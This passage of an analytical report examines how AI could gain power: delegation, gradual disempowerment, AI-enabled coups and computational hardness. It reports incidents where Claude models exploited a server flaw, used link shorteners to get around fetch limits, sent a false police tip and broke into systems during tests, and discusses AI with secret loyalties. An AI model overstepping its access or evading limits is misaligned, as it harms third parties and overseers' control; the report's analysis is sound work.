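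These assessments mainly concern how much AI could add to what a person or group can already do, and none contains the claim that an AI can make a biological weapon on its own. The danger therefore depends on who has access to the models and what other resources they have. A well-equipped laboratory might need help with only one difficult step, while a novice would need help with nearly all of them.

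### Power to harm and power to govern

Skill in biology is more likely than skill at persuasion to cause a catastrophe in Sotala's sense. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed more than ten million people, and a virus has no intelligence. Unlike a disease, toxic chemicals don't keep spreading without further help from whoever released them, so a tool like the one Urbina and colleagues used is less likely to lead to deaths on that scale.

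However, biological skill gives the power to harm but not to govern, and usually gives it to the human user who decides to cause the harm. A pandemic does not put anyone in charge, and whoever releases a disease cannot choose who is spared. If an AI depended on human workers for its electricity and repairs, a pandemic would also kill the people who kept it running.

States can use nuclear threats to make others obey because they have governments that can negotiate and armed forces that can protect them. An AI that tried to do the same with the threat of a biological attack would have to convince people that it could carry out the attack and would hold back if they complied, while preventing them from finding and disabling it. It would need to be good at strategy and persuasion as well as biology.

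Skill at persuasion is more likely than skill at biology to lead to control, because leaders govern through people who accept their decisions. Persuasion can also cause a catastrophe if it works on people who command weapons. But a persuasive AI would need to choose the right people, remember what it had told them and keep them loyal while rivals tried to win them back. The experiments tested short conversations about a single opinion or request, so they provide little evidence that current models can do this.

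The two skills would be more dangerous together. An AI that knew how to make a biological weapon but had no laboratory could try to persuade someone to do the work. It would have to find a person with the right training and equipment who was willing to commit mass murder, and most people with that training would refuse. A malicious group that already had such a person would not need a persuasive AI, and might need only a narrow tool or a general model to help with the parts the group could not do itself.

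## Can an AI be given power it could not have taken?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large companies was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated the crash together. They concluded in that September's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* that a simple program for selling futures contracts had helped set it off.

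The investment company using the program owned many shares and wanted protection in case prices fell, so it decided to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company's trader could have sold them in one block, passed the sale to a broker or managed it personally. Instead, the trader used the program, which sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size, handled partly by staff, had taken the company more than five hours.

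It started on a day when markets were nervous about economic news from Europe, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by a CFTC commissioner (Chilton, 2010). By mid-afternoon, sellers were having trouble finding buyers.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. Their programs avoided holding many contracts for long, so they soon began selling too, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, and because the investment company's program set its selling speed by the volume, it sold even faster.

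Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many automated systems there stopped trading because prices were moving so abruptly, and buyers disappeared. A few shares sold for a cent. Futures stopped falling when their exchange's computers halted trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. The stock exchanges later cancelled the trades with the most absurd prices.

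The program was not the only cause, since its orders made up less than 9% of the trading while it ran. In 2015 American prosecutors also charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

Still, the program had almost no skill. It was dangerous because a company had given it $4.1 billion of contracts to sell and no instruction to slow down. Its effect on the market wasn't power in the full sense, because nobody had chosen to cause a crash, but a system that can do so much damage by accident could also do it on purpose.

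### Why people hand over decisions

An AI can seize power against people's wishes, or people can delegate power to it. An AI may need very little skill to receive delegated power, because it only has to be worth using.

Suppose an insurer pays its staff $20 to settle each claim, and their mistakes cost another $3. An AI settles a claim for $2 but makes worse mistakes, which cost $8, so each claim costs the insurer $10 instead of $23. The insurer can cut its prices, and its competitors must use AI too or lose customers. Within a few years, AI could be deciding most of a country's insurance claims, even though it was never better at the job than people. If customers bear the cost of the mistakes, the insurer has even more reason to switch.

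Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give important work only to systems that have proved reliable. The example shows that "reliable" may only mean reliable enough to save money. The need for speed creates the same pressure, because a trading firm whose staff approved every order would lose to firms that let computers trade without approval.

In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who says that organisations in general converge on advancing AI and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal. That is an insider's impression, and nobody has measured how strong the pressure to do this is.

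### Gradual disempowerment

In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how people could lose control without any AI rebelling. Machine learning is better at achieving goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals they can't easily measure, such as less actual crime. As long as the measurements improve, people have reason to hand over more decisions to AI systems. Eventually human reasoning can't compete with these systems, and people lose any real ability to steer society, even though the measurements still look good.

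Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) broaden this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, skilled and willing to cooperate. If AI replaces human labour and thinking, both reasons become weaker.

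Companies pay people because they need their work, and people influence what companies produce by spending their wages. If AI does most jobs more cheaply, less money goes to workers and more to whoever owns the AI. Companies then have less reason to make what ordinary people want and more reason to make things other companies want, such as chips and electricity. People might still live well for a while, since total production could grow enormously. But they would have less say in what the economy produces, and AI businesses might eventually outbid them for land and energy.

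Culture has also depended on people, because until recently an idea could spread only if people repeated it. An idea that quickly ruined everyone who believed it wouldn't spread far. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, and some people have become attached to chatbots. If most cultural activity took place between machines, or between a machine and one person, beliefs that were bad for people could spread and change much faster than they do now.

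States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so even harsh rulers have to keep some of them cooperative. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for administration, policing and defence would need its citizens much less. Elections might continue, but the government would have less to fear from a strike or an uprising. Oil-rich countries are a partial comparison. Their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxing their people, and many are autocratic. Norway has remained a democracy, but it was already one when it found oil.

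Normally one of these systems can help correct another, as when voters elect a government that regulates companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence may instead reinforce one another, because economic power influences politics and culture, which in turn affect the economy. A state that restricted AI might also fall behind its rivals. The researchers conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI ever tried to take it.

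Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that events are moving this way as fast as people expected. In a lecture described in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball imagined describing today's AI, five or ten years ago, to people who believed AI would displace humans. They would probably have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than there is. This is good evidence that greater capability leads to power slowly, but weaker evidence about how much power AI will eventually gain. Ball accepts that the outlook would change if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people.

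*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, raises a different objection. It points out that these scenarios assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. But people who lose their jobs and status can vote for restrictions, strike or riot, and a slow process gives them time to do so. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if people react too late, or if competition between countries keeps them from acting.

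Institutions may also keep needing people. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Social Technology*, that even artificial general intelligence would not necessarily bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, officials and citizens will keep some of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

Pensioners are a problem for the argument too. Most of them do no paid work, yet governments in many democracies treat them generously because they vote. People whom AI had made economically unnecessary might keep their influence in the same way. However, pensioners live among workers who are their children and expect to grow old themselves. An AI workforce would have neither reason to care about retired humans, and would do so only if its developers had succeeded in making it care.

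This scenario requires more capability than the insurance example. An AI can take over a routine task while being worse at it than people, but to make most human labour unnecessary, it would have to be able to do most human jobs. Current models can't do that yet, as Epoch AI found when it tested them on its own office work. Human-level AI would be enough, though, if it were cheap and plentiful.

### AI-enabled coups

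Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of power that nobody plans, but a few people could also deliberately use AI to take power from everyone else. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

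AI could remove this protection by doing the work of people who might refuse. The report identifies three dangers:

- Institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally. A general whose drones and planning systems obeyed only the general would not have to persuade any officers.
- An AI could have a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Someone at an AI company might build it into a model that other organisations, including the army, later used.
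- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that helps with seizing power, such as systems for designing weapons or planning strategy, while everyone who might resist had only weaker systems.

The people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the top AI projects. According to the report, they could succeed even in established democracies.

Forethought's report focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. An AI could do this without being superintelligent. An AI that is dangerous because of its loyalty may need even less skill. For example, a machine that replaces a soldier at a checkpoint could be dangerous without being a better soldier, if it obeys orders that the soldier would have refused.

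In such a coup, people supply most of what the AI lacks. A president already has legal authority, control of the budget and officials who are used to obeying, none of which an AI could easily get by hacking or persuasion.

At first, the power would belong to the people who controlled the AI. But they would have replaced their human supporters with machines, so they might have few people to help them if the machines stopped obeying. Roman emperors had a similar problem with their bodyguards, who murdered several of them. A coup could therefore put an AI in a position to take power itself, even if it could never have reached that position alone.

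### Access in recent incidents

No AI has yet helped anyone take over a country, but some recent incidents show how much access matters in less dramatic cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described unintended actions Claude took on real websites. Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies.

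Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked the tip as spam. It took two months for anyone to detect the mistake and tell the police, who called the delay unacceptable.

Anyone with a web browser can fill in a form, so a more intelligent model would have had no advantage here. Haiku could send the tip because it had live internet access during a test. Anthropic found that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The consequences might have been worse if detectives had taken the tip seriously, or if the form had cancelled a benefit or ordered an inspection.

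A mistake about access also led to the break-ins by more capable Anthropic models during that summer's security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows that outsiders can exploit the access a company gives its AI. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the attackers used a tampered download for software developers and a fake recruitment process. Binance's internal AI tools then helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on its cryptocurrency wallets. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

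Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, thinks the attack was new only in that the victim's own AI became part of it. The other steps required no AI. The attackers might have succeeded without the AI, and it's hard to say how much of the $6.34 billion they got because of it.

The AI tool gained nothing from the theft and had no aim of its own. Binance had made the tool useful by connecting it to internal systems, and those connections were just as useful to the thieves. When a company gives an AI permission to do something, anyone who can deceive or take control of that AI gets a chance to do it too.

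Binance recovered quickly and had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by the end of October. This recovery, like the cancellation of trades after the flash crash, was possible because the rest of the financial system still worked and people still controlled it.

### When can people take the power back?

An AI has the power people delegate to it until they take it back, just as a prime minister has power until parliament dismisses them. If an AI can move billions of dollars this afternoon, its operators' ability to close its account tonight doesn't reduce what it can do before then.

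People's ability to withdraw an AI's access does limit what it can do against their wishes, especially when withdrawing it is practical. If its operators can stop it, an AI can do only what they approve of, don't notice or notice too late. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o even though many users objected, because the model ran on OpenAI's computers.

Withdrawing power from an AI can become impractical for several reasons, one of which is lack of time. In the flash crash, the futures market fell by 1.7% in the last 15 seconds before trading stopped, which was hardly enough time for people to confer and decide to stop it. The exchange prevented a worse fall because it had automated that decision.

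Withdrawing an AI also becomes harder as people lose the ability to do the work themselves. A hospital that has just started using AI to schedule operations can go back to its old system in a day. Ten years later, it may have no staff who know how to do the scheduling, and would have to cancel operations if it switched the AI off. A company might also be unable to afford to stop using AI while its competitors still use it, even if all of them would prefer to stop together.

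People may also not realise that anything is wrong. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, fears above all that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Sam Altman described a similar possibility, in which a society relies on AI systems it can't really understand and drifts in a strange direction without malice from anyone (The Washington Times, 2025).

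In all these situations, people could still switch the AI off if they noticed the problem, agreed to act and accepted the consequences. The technology would therefore not be "prepotent" in Critch and Krueger's sense. But if AI also ran the police, the armed forces and the data centres, an order to switch it off would take effect only if the AI obeyed, and its power would be as secure as if the AI had seized it.

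Nobody knows how close any organisation is to that point. Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, uses the term "AI Handoff" in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) for the process of people giving AI systems significant decision-making power. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo wants governments to require reports on how much of this work AI companies have automated. Such figures would help people notice growing dependence while it was still easy to reverse.

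### Should people hand over decisions?

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly over how much power people should give to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembles the argument that people should drive less if self-driving cars prove safer. If AI becomes better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases, insisting on human decisions would lead to avoidable deaths.

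Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems would one day lead scientific research and give orders to the humans involved. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives took the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Ball complained in an essay and lecture about what he calls the "silent consensus", in which many people in the industry think AI will inevitably end up running companies and governments, whether or not they think that is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes meeting an employee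 of a large AI company who held this view. He didn't prefer that outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that he too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he has a "mixed" view. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he thinks would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

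Altman and Amodei therefore say nearly the same thing about government. Their agreement settles less than it seems to, because doing enough of a government's tasks can amount to governing. If an AI decided every application for a visa, a pension or a building permit, parliament would still make the laws, but the AI would determine how they applied to most people.

Mowshowitz agrees that handing power to AI is a bad plan but thinks the companies have no better one. He points out that AI already makes some decisions, including when it writes software for him. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI and keep dangerous systems too weak to do serious harm. Mowshowitz objects that this would require a limit on the speed of progress, which nobody knows how to set or enforce. He thinks the only workable alternative is not to build superintelligence.

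Giving an AI a task is hardest to distinguish from giving it power when the task is building the next AI. Amodei says this work may need limits, because models could otherwise improve faster than people could control them or adapt. Anthropic has already delegated much of this work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), the company said Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September.

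## Does computational hardness limit what an AI can do?

An AI with skill, numbers and access still has to work out how to use them, and some problems take more computation than any computer could ever perform. Computational complexity theory studies how much computation different problems require. The limits it identifies apply to every program, however intelligent, and several writers have argued that these limits would keep AI from becoming very powerful.

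### How hard problems get out of hand

The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether all the rules on a list can be satisfied at once. Suppose a manager is planning who works on Sunday. Each rule mentions up to three people, such as "Ana works, or Ben works, or Carol stays at home". This rule alone is easy to satisfy, because it forbids only the plans in which Ana and Ben stay at home and Carol works. With a hundred people and several hundred overlapping rules, a change that satisfies one rule often breaks another.

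The manager could try every possible plan. For n people there are 2ⁿ plans, so each extra person doubles the number. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains this count for true-or-false variables in general. The table shows how long the search would take on a computer that checks a billion plans a second, compared with a method that needed only n³ steps.

| People | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
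|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 milliseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 80 | 0.5 milliseconds | 38 million years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more people in the same time.

A problem belongs to the class P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³. It belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because the manager can check a finished plan one rule at a time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nearly all experts believe that some problems in NP are outside P, written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

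A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Two examples are 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities.

These classes describe worst-case running time, the longest a method takes on any input of a given size. Many inputs are much easier. For example, if every rule on the manager's list included "or Ana works", the manager could satisfy them all by putting Ana on the plan.

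Clever methods can also improve on trying every possibility. Cook describes a 1985 method by Monien and Speckenmeyer that solves 3-SAT in roughly 1.618ⁿ steps. For a hundred people, this takes about 25,000 years instead of 40 trillion, but the time still grows exponentially with the number of people.

### The argument that hardness keeps AI weak

The writer Ramez Naam applied this kind of reasoning to AI that designs better AI. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which criticises the argument, quotes Naam's example of computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows quickly with the size of the problem. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take N² steps for a problem of size N. Naam argued that if designing intelligence were also an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent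 as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

The 70% figure is √2 divided by 2, and the calculation leaves out that the human team had just built something twice as intelligent as itself. In a follow-up post, Naam used a model in which a builder with intelligence 1 can create an AI with intelligence 2. If the difficulty of building an AI grows with the square of its intelligence, and its capacity for work grows in proportion to its intelligence, the new AI could build one with intelligence 2.8, which could build one with 3.4, and the series would level off at 4. Naam is right that such a series doesn't grow without limit. But an AI four times as intelligent as a whole research team might still be very powerful, and the model leaves out the general improvement of computers over time.

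Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can make progress on them will always have work. Branwen points out that Myhrvold's examples of what AI does well, chess and Go, are computationally hard in the same way.

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams (2026), who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, complains that people worry about superintelligence without being able to define intelligence or prove anything about it. Hardness has an exact definition, and a hard problem is equally hard for every solver. Adams therefore expects hard problems to limit any AI as they limit people, and suggests that people could deliberately use them to create more obstacles, as cryptographers do.

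To get from such observations to the conclusion that AI will be weak, one needs several more assumptions. Branwen supplies them, and they run roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The most capable agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
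5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. Each AI will therefore have only small long-term effects, and so will all AIs together.

Branwen accepts that the reasoning is valid but thinks that each of the first five steps is questionable or false.

### Are real tasks worst cases?

An NP-hard problem is out of reach only if the method must give the exact answer for every possible input. Few real tasks require this. Programs called SAT solvers routinely help engineers check software and prove theorems, and some of the planning problems they solve have millions of variables. Trying every possibility for a million variables would take 2^1,000,000 steps, a number with about 300,000 digits. The solvers succeed because real problems usually have a lot of structure. In the manager's plan, one person's holiday may force a colleague to work, which determines where a third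 person must be, and so on until few choices remain.

Similarly, Branwen reports that people have solved the travelling salesman problem for as many as 85,900 cities, although a method that was slow on every input would fail with far fewer. A delivery company can also save most of the computation by accepting a route that is nearly the shortest.

Programmers sometimes deliberately choose a method with a bad worst case. Quicksort, a common sorting method, can take about n² steps to sort n names, or a trillion steps for a million names. Merge sort never needs more than about 20 million steps for the same list. Programmers often prefer Quicksort anyway, because it is usually faster and the lists that slow it down are rare. But an attacker who can choose the list may be able to supply a bad one. Worst cases therefore matter more when an opponent picks the problem, as in cryptography.

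People can also change a task until it becomes easy. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so the owners put lines or barcodes on the floor to show it where it is.

The abilities that would give an AI power do not seem to depend on solving worst cases. A formal version of persuasion is NP-complete, yet AI models have beaten world champion debaters at persuading people, and the debaters couldn't solve the worst cases either. Likewise, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network by finding one working route. It did not have to find the shortest route or prove that every network has a working one.

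### Equal limits, unequal abilities

Adams is right that intelligence can't make a computationally hard problem easy. But that limit applies to everyone, and it doesn't protect people from an AI, which could be dangerous while staying well within it.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, points out that P ≠ NP, if true, limits human brains as well as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution (heuristics are rules of thumb that usually work). They wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly. Aaronson adds that a proof of P = NP would not guarantee a robot uprising.

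Extra computation helps less the faster a problem's difficulty grows with its size. Suppose one agent can do a million times as much computation as another. If a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, the stronger agent can handle only 20 more variables, so the hardness argument is correct about such problems. But it can handle inputs 100 times as large if the problem takes n³ steps, and 1,000 times as large if it takes n² steps, as Naam's own example does.

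A better method can matter more than a faster computer. An agent using the 1985 method for 3-SAT could handle 44% more variables than one that tried every possibility, however much time they both had. Careful programming and specialised chips can also make the same method thousands of times faster. Complexity theorists ignore these speedups, which they call constant factors, to study how running time grows as inputs become very large.

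Branwen also objects that Naam's argument assumes fixed resources, whereas a capable agent can acquire more. If the effective supply of computing keeps growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after ten years the largest problem anyone could solve by trying every possibility would have only about 33 more variables. For a task that takes n² steps on an input of size n, the same growth would allow inputs 100,000 times as large.

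Complexity theory can't support the claims about rewards, because those claims aren't about computation. If two companies bid for a contract and one offers a slightly better price, it gets the whole contract. Small advantages can also compound, and small effects can add up to a large one when a developer can run millions of copies of the same AI.

These limits mean that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, as Genewein and colleagues say. But an AI would not need to be omnipotent to overpower opponents who face the same limits.

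### Is human-like AI too hard to build?

Another version of the argument concerns how developers build AI. In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, which offers a proof that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning in any practical amount of time. They imagined an engineer who has ideal data about how people behave in different situations and wants a method for turning it into a program that behaves the same way. They argued that this task is intractable even if the program needs to do only somewhat better than chance. In their view, any AI that companies build in the near future will be at best a "decoy" that looks like human cognition.

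The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof assumes, without justification, that the pairs of situations and behaviours in the data could follow almost any pattern. Human behaviour follows particular patterns. Similarly, a proof that no method could learn every possible secret code from samples of coded messages wouldn't show that nobody can learn English from English sentences.

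Guerzhoy saw two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would first need to define "human-like" precisely. They would also have to account for which patterns a particular system learns most easily, since a system well suited to learning human behaviour might succeed where a general method would fail.

Even if someone repaired the proof, we could infer little from it about dangerous power, because an AI can be dangerous without resembling a person. The models that took over AISI's test networks learned to hack without learning everything that people can do.

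### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, then 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time, but it might take only slightly more. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger limit, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, defines it as the claim that there is some fixed number c above zero such that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, this minimum would double with every ten extra variables, whatever method anyone invented. Researchers used the hypothesis to derive limits for many other problems.

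In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the central idea on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens without human input. Both companies verified their proofs with Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes this many steps:

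2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The logarithms are natural, written "ln" below. The O means that the exponent may contain a constant multiplier, which OpenAI did not state. As n grows, (ln ln n)/√(ln n) shrinks towards zero, so however small c is, the exponent eventually falls below cn, which the hypothesis ruled out.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the main idea with an example. Three switches, A, B and C, must obey two rules, "A or B is on" and "B or C is on". Of the eight possible settings, five obey both rules. Because the rules share B, one can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply the results, which would be much quicker for large problems.

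The algorithm replaces B in the second rule with a mixture of B and C, in proportions set by a number T. When T is 0, the mixture is all B. When T is 1, it is all C, so the rule becomes "C or C is on" and no longer involves B. The problem then splits into two separate parts with 3 solutions and 1 solution, so the total is their product, 3. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the total follows the straight line 5 − 2T. Someone who knows that the line has height 3 and slope −2 at T = 1 can work back to T = 0 and get the answer, 5, without counting the original problem's solutions directly.

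In a large problem the line becomes a complicated curve, and the algorithm needs the curve's height and rates of change at several settings of the dial, which take a lot of computation to find. OpenAI's model found a way to keep the total amount of computation below 2ⁿ for large enough problems. An appendix to its paper proves the bound above by a related but different method.

### When would the new algorithm help?

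The algorithm beats trying every possibility only if the hidden constant C is smaller than √(ln n)/(ln ln n).

Suppose n is 10^10,000. Then ln n is 10,000 × 2.3026, or about 23,026. Its square root is 151.7 and its natural logarithm is 10.04. Dividing the first by the second gives 15.1. A hidden constant of about 15 would therefore delay any gain until a problem had nearly 10^10,000 variables. (For exactly 15, the crossover is at about 10^9,800.)

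| Number of variables | Largest constant at which the algorithm gains |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 1 billion | 1.5 |
| 10⁸⁰ (roughly the atoms in the observable universe) | 2.6 |
| 10^10,000 | 15.1 |

With a constant of 15 and a thousand variables, the bound would be 2^11,030 steps, while trying every possibility takes only 2^1,000.

The figure of 10^10,000 also appears in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), which reports that Anthropic's own analysis puts its algorithm's crossover beyond that number of variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) reports a different remark from Anthropic's paper, that the algorithm beats trying everything only when log m is above 8,000, where m is the number of rules. That threshold is about 10^2,400 rules if the logarithm is to base 2, or 10^3,500 if it is natural.

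The two figures may describe different cases. Majdoddin calculates that for problems with as many rules as variables, Anthropic's algorithm as published would overtake the best existing methods at about 2^33,858 rules. That is roughly 10^10,200, which is close to Voss's figure. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that the algorithm would overtake them at 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, a number with more than 600 billion digits.

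The constant in OpenAI's proof is much worse than 15. Dias and Lima calculated that it is about 600,000 for random problems with about 4.26 rules per variable, where OpenAI has a slightly better bound without the "log log n". For any problem with a limited number of rules per variable, they found that the proof doesn't guarantee any gain until the number of variables and rules together has more than a billion binary digits.

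Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that OpenAI's better algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and rules. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's paper and, in *Galactus the Devourer*, gives a far larger threshold of 10^(10^25) variables. His number matches a stricter condition that Dias and Lima also found in the paper. The disagreement makes no practical difference because no computer could store a problem of either size.

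Better engineering won't be enough to make these methods useful, so a practical method would need a new idea. Majdoddin reduced the estimate for general 3-SAT to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables, but also estimated that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid as Anthropic's could provide a gain below about 2^6,000 variables.

### What the refutation left standing

The new algorithms would help little with most other hard problems, even if they were fast. Fortnow notes that they offer nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Suppose the translation turned 100 cities into 10,000 variables. Even a method that solved 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(n/10) steps would then take 2^1,000 steps, while existing methods for the original problem take roughly 2^100.

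The limits that researchers derived from the hypothesis may also survive with small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out somewhat faster methods, such as one that solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps. The new algorithms don't come close to that speed. The paper shows that many results based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under the older hypothesis with very slightly smaller exponents.

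Two other widely believed limits were beaten at about the same time, also by tiny margins. One concerned 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best methods took about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and researchers thought that no method could lower the exponent to any fixed number below 2. Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic found an algorithm that takes n^1.9992 steps. For a list of a million numbers, this saves about 1% of the steps if the constant factors are equal.

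Recht blames the gap between such results and practical computing on how the field defines efficiency. In 1965, Jack Edmonds described a "good" algorithm but warned against applying any definition too strictly. Later researchers treated polynomial time as good and exponential time as bad. But a method that takes n^1,000 steps counts as polynomial, even though it would need 2^1,000 steps for an input of size 2. Recht calls methods too slow to run in our universe "galactic algorithms" and thinks complexity theorists have lost sight of the practical problems they began with.

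Recht's criticism also counts against the argument that hardness keeps AI weak. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis had been limiting AI, AI should have become more capable when the hypothesis was disproved. It didn't, because no program was anywhere near the limit the hypothesis described. The day after the announcements, SAT solvers were as fast as before and failed on the same problems.

The refutation does weaken Adams's reason for relying on hardness, which is that it rests on settled theorems while arguments about intelligence rest on intuition. Many claims about hardness are conjectures, and experts had believed the refuted one for 27 years. P ≠ NP is better supported. Gasarch believes it mainly because a fast method for 3-SAT would provide fast methods for every problem in NP. The new algorithms do not provide such methods.

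### VP ≠ VNP

In November, AI models proved that a limit exists for calculations that use only addition and multiplication, after disproving another limit in October.

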